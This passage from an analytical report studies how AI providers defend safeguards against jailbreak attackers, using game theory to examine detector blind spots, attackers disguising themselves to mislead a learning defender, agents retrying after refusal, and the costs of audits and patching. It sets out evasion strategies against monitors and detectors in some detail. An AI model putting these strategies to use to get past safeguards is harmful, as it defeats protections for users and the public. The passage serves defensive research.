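Unfamiliar attacks were a more serious problem. When the researchers tried two automated methods that were absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the attempts that produced harmful answers. A second system caught 51 and 79 per cent. It starts from a request that has already drawn a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the question, and tests whether the same jailbreak gets answers to other harmful questions. It therefore can't stop the first use of a jailbreak. It also wrongly flagged 1 per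 cent of honest requests in the main dataset.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. This is reasonable for someone who pastes in a popular jailbreak, but much less so for the person who wrote the jailbreak. Self-labelling could even help an attacker who adapts, because any jailbreak the detector misses is labelled an honest request in the next round of training.

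### Strategic attackers who act naive

Attackers can also deliberately make the records misleading. At the balanced split, both routes give strategic attackers a payoff of 3.75, so they lose nothing by imitating naive ones and asking outright nine times in ten. The provider then sees only 10 per cent of attempts on route B, concludes that q is zero and moves all its coverage to A, which raises the payoff from B to 6.

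The deception hurts the provider when strategic attackers are numerous or especially dangerous. If they make up 30 per cent of attackers and each does ten times as much harm as a naive one, the deception raises the provider's loss from 13.88 to 18.42 per attacker. But if all attackers do equal harm and fewer than 58 per cent are strategic, full coverage of A is the better policy anyway, so the provider loses nothing by being deceived.

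Researchers have studied this kind of deception in Stackelberg games, where the defender (the leader) often has to learn from attacks before choosing a policy. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises existing learning methods for assuming, too optimistically, that attackers respond truthfully. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove that, under several assumptions about how the leader learns, the follower (here, the attacker) can always calculate which false payoffs to act on to get the best or nearly the best possible result.

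*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha) gives the defender a way to respond to deception. In its model, most attackers follow quantal response with the same unknown λ, which measures how closely their choices follow their payoffs. One perfectly rational attacker hides among them and adds misleading attacks to the record. A defender who fits a single λ to all the attacks gets the wrong value and chooses a policy that benefits the deceiver.

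Their more suspicious defender works backwards from the λ it learned. For each possible true λ, it calculates which false value the deceiver would most want it to learn, and keeps every true λ that would have led to the value it found. Several usually fit, so the result is a range. The defender then chooses the policy that does best against the worst λ in that range, while also planning for the rational attacker's best response.

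In simulated games, this defender did significantly better than one that trusted the record, and its advantage grew with the deceiver's share of the attacks. The deceiver did worse as its share rose, because the defender knew the share and planned more of its policy around a rational opponent. A real provider wouldn't know the share. Butler and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and that the deceiver doesn't expect the correction. In their terms, the deceiver is at level 2, and a level-3 attacker would allow for the correction when choosing what to fake.

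The two-route example suggests a simpler defence: collecting data when attackers must give up a lot to disguise themselves. At 80 per cent coverage of A, a strategic attacker gets 2 from A and 4.8 from B, so each disguised attempt on A gives up 2.8. If the deception succeeds, each later attempt yields 6 instead of the 3.75 available at the balanced split. An attacker therefore needs about five later attempts to make up for four disguised ones.

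Another reason for small attackers not to pretend is that one person's attempts hardly affect the provider's estimate. Each would do better to use B now and leave the pretending to others. Forgoing B to mislead the provider is more plausible for an organisation that controls many accounts and expects to keep using them.

### When an AI agent does the reasoning

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, could supply the reasoning that a naive attacker lacks. If they halved the trouble of studying the safeguards in the earlier calculation, to a range of 0 to 4.5, the provider's best coverage of A would fall from 81 to 72 per cent and its loss would rise from 2.98 to 3.37. As the trouble approached zero, the best policy would approach the balanced split.

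How well models reason about opponents is easier to measure than how much they help misusers. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, compared two Claude models with students and experts in a two-player version of the guessing game. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is the safest choice, but only 12 per cent of the students and 38 per cent of the experts chose it. The smaller model, given an elaborate character to play and questions to guide its decision, came within 0.02 of the average human level, while the larger model was generally further from it. Because the researchers were trying to make the models imitate people, these results don't show how deeply the models could have reasoned.

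*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 study that gave models more freedom. Leading models guessed about 18 in the group version of the game, compared with 37 for people. A guess of 18 lies between level 2 and level 3.

Teo's own tests used a single family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found much less. The largest model guessed 44 almost every time, which is shallower than level 1. In a repeated game about contributing to a common fund, people gave less over the rounds, but the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level for each kind of game and don't update it during play. The paper is a working draft about fairly small models, and Teo notes that larger ones in another study changed their behaviour in the final round.

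*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports a more demanding test. In many standard games, players at different levels make the same choice, as the level-1 and level-4 attackers do in the two-route example. Models may also have read the published solutions to these games. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built one new game and altered three familiar ones so that nearly every level up to 10 leads to a different choice. They tested four models, first telling them the opponent's level and then giving them only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models reached exactly the right level, from the least to the most accurate model.

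| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferring it from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting money, with a bonus for slightly undercutting the other player | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a fixed sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When told an opponent's level of reasoning, the models could follow chains of reasoning far longer than the one or two steps typical of people, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least accurate, usually stopped one step short. Inferring the level from the opponent's behaviour was much harder for most of the models in three of the four games. That task is closer to an attacker's position, because a provider doesn't announce how it reasons and a few refusals are poorer evidence than 30 recorded moves.

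It is also unclear how the models reach their answers. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that earlier tests look for strategic reasoning but don't isolate the mechanism behind it. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with games that had random payoffs, which suggests that some apparent reasoning is recall. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models that reason before answering are limited by their computing budget, the amount of text they can handle and their training, whereas people reach cognitive limits after one or two steps of reasoning. If so, the laboratory average for people would be a poor guide to attackers who use such models.

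None of these studies involved safeguards or misuse. The experimenters supplied the rules and the payoffs, which an attacker would have to guess. The studies also don't show whether a model would help an attacker plan around a provider's checks, whether naive attackers would think to ask, or whether the plan would work.

An agent might not need to reason deeply anyway. Suppose it tries A and, if stopped, tries B. Against the balanced split, it gains an average of 3.75 from the first attempt. That attempt is stopped 62.5 per cent of the time, and the second then gains another 3.75 on average, for an expected total of 6.09. With its best response, about 83 per cent coverage of A, the provider still loses 5.83 on average. Repetition therefore does more damage here than a single attempt, however well reasoned, so limits on repeated attempts, such as account bans, become more valuable.

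### What the remedies cost

Random audits can reveal new jailbreaks that a self-trained detector has been labelling as honest, and supply correct labels for the next round of training. But if strategic attackers ask outright to mislead the provider, an audit will show only that they asked outright, not that they are strategic. To detect this disguise, the provider has to audit at a level of coverage where asking outright and jailbreaking give attackers different gains. That may mean higher losses, on top of the reading and the intrusion on honest users that any audit involves.

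Slow policy changes give attackers time to respond before the provider draws conclusions. Shao and colleagues apply this remedy to hidden rules. Their decision-maker changes the rule only after a set number of mistakes (12 if γ is 0.9), by which time people's beliefs have nearly caught up with the current rule. Every correction may therefore take 12 mistakes instead of one, which would be unacceptable if a single mistake could help someone build a weapon.

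Moving slowly doesn't by itself prevent the cycle described at the start of this section. A provider that took small steps towards whatever policy looked best for the current q would eventually reach 99 per cent coverage of A, where it would lose 3.75, the same as at the balanced split. It would lose less if it measured its actual losses at each step and stopped when they began to rise, at about 81 per cent. Slow changes therefore depend on audits to estimate the harm from attempts that got through.

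Held-out data are records that the provider sets aside for checking a model rather than building it. Piet and colleagues tested each week's detector on the following week's requests, which is a fairer test than a random sample from the same week because it shows whether the detector still works as requests change. This test does little to reveal deception, since attackers can disguise themselves in both weeks. A better check would use records that attackers had no reason to falsify, such as those from before a safeguard existed or from a small, randomly chosen group of accounts kept under an older policy. However, old records go out of date, and the older policy may let through attempts that the new one would have stopped.

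Fast patching works best against copying. In the example with 49 copiers, if they gave up once the published disguise was blocked, the loss per attacker would fall from 3.79 to about 0.85 without moving any coverage from A. Patching does much less against the person who wrote the disguise, who learns from the patch that the provider has noticed and can start on another. Hurried patches also risk more wrong refusals.

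The provider has to patch quickly and change policy slowly, and it can do both if it keeps them separate. It can block a particular jailbreak within a day while changing how it divides coverage between routes only every few weeks. It should record the date of every patch, because a patch on route B in the middle of a test could send attackers back to route A, and that move could look like a response to the change in coverage.
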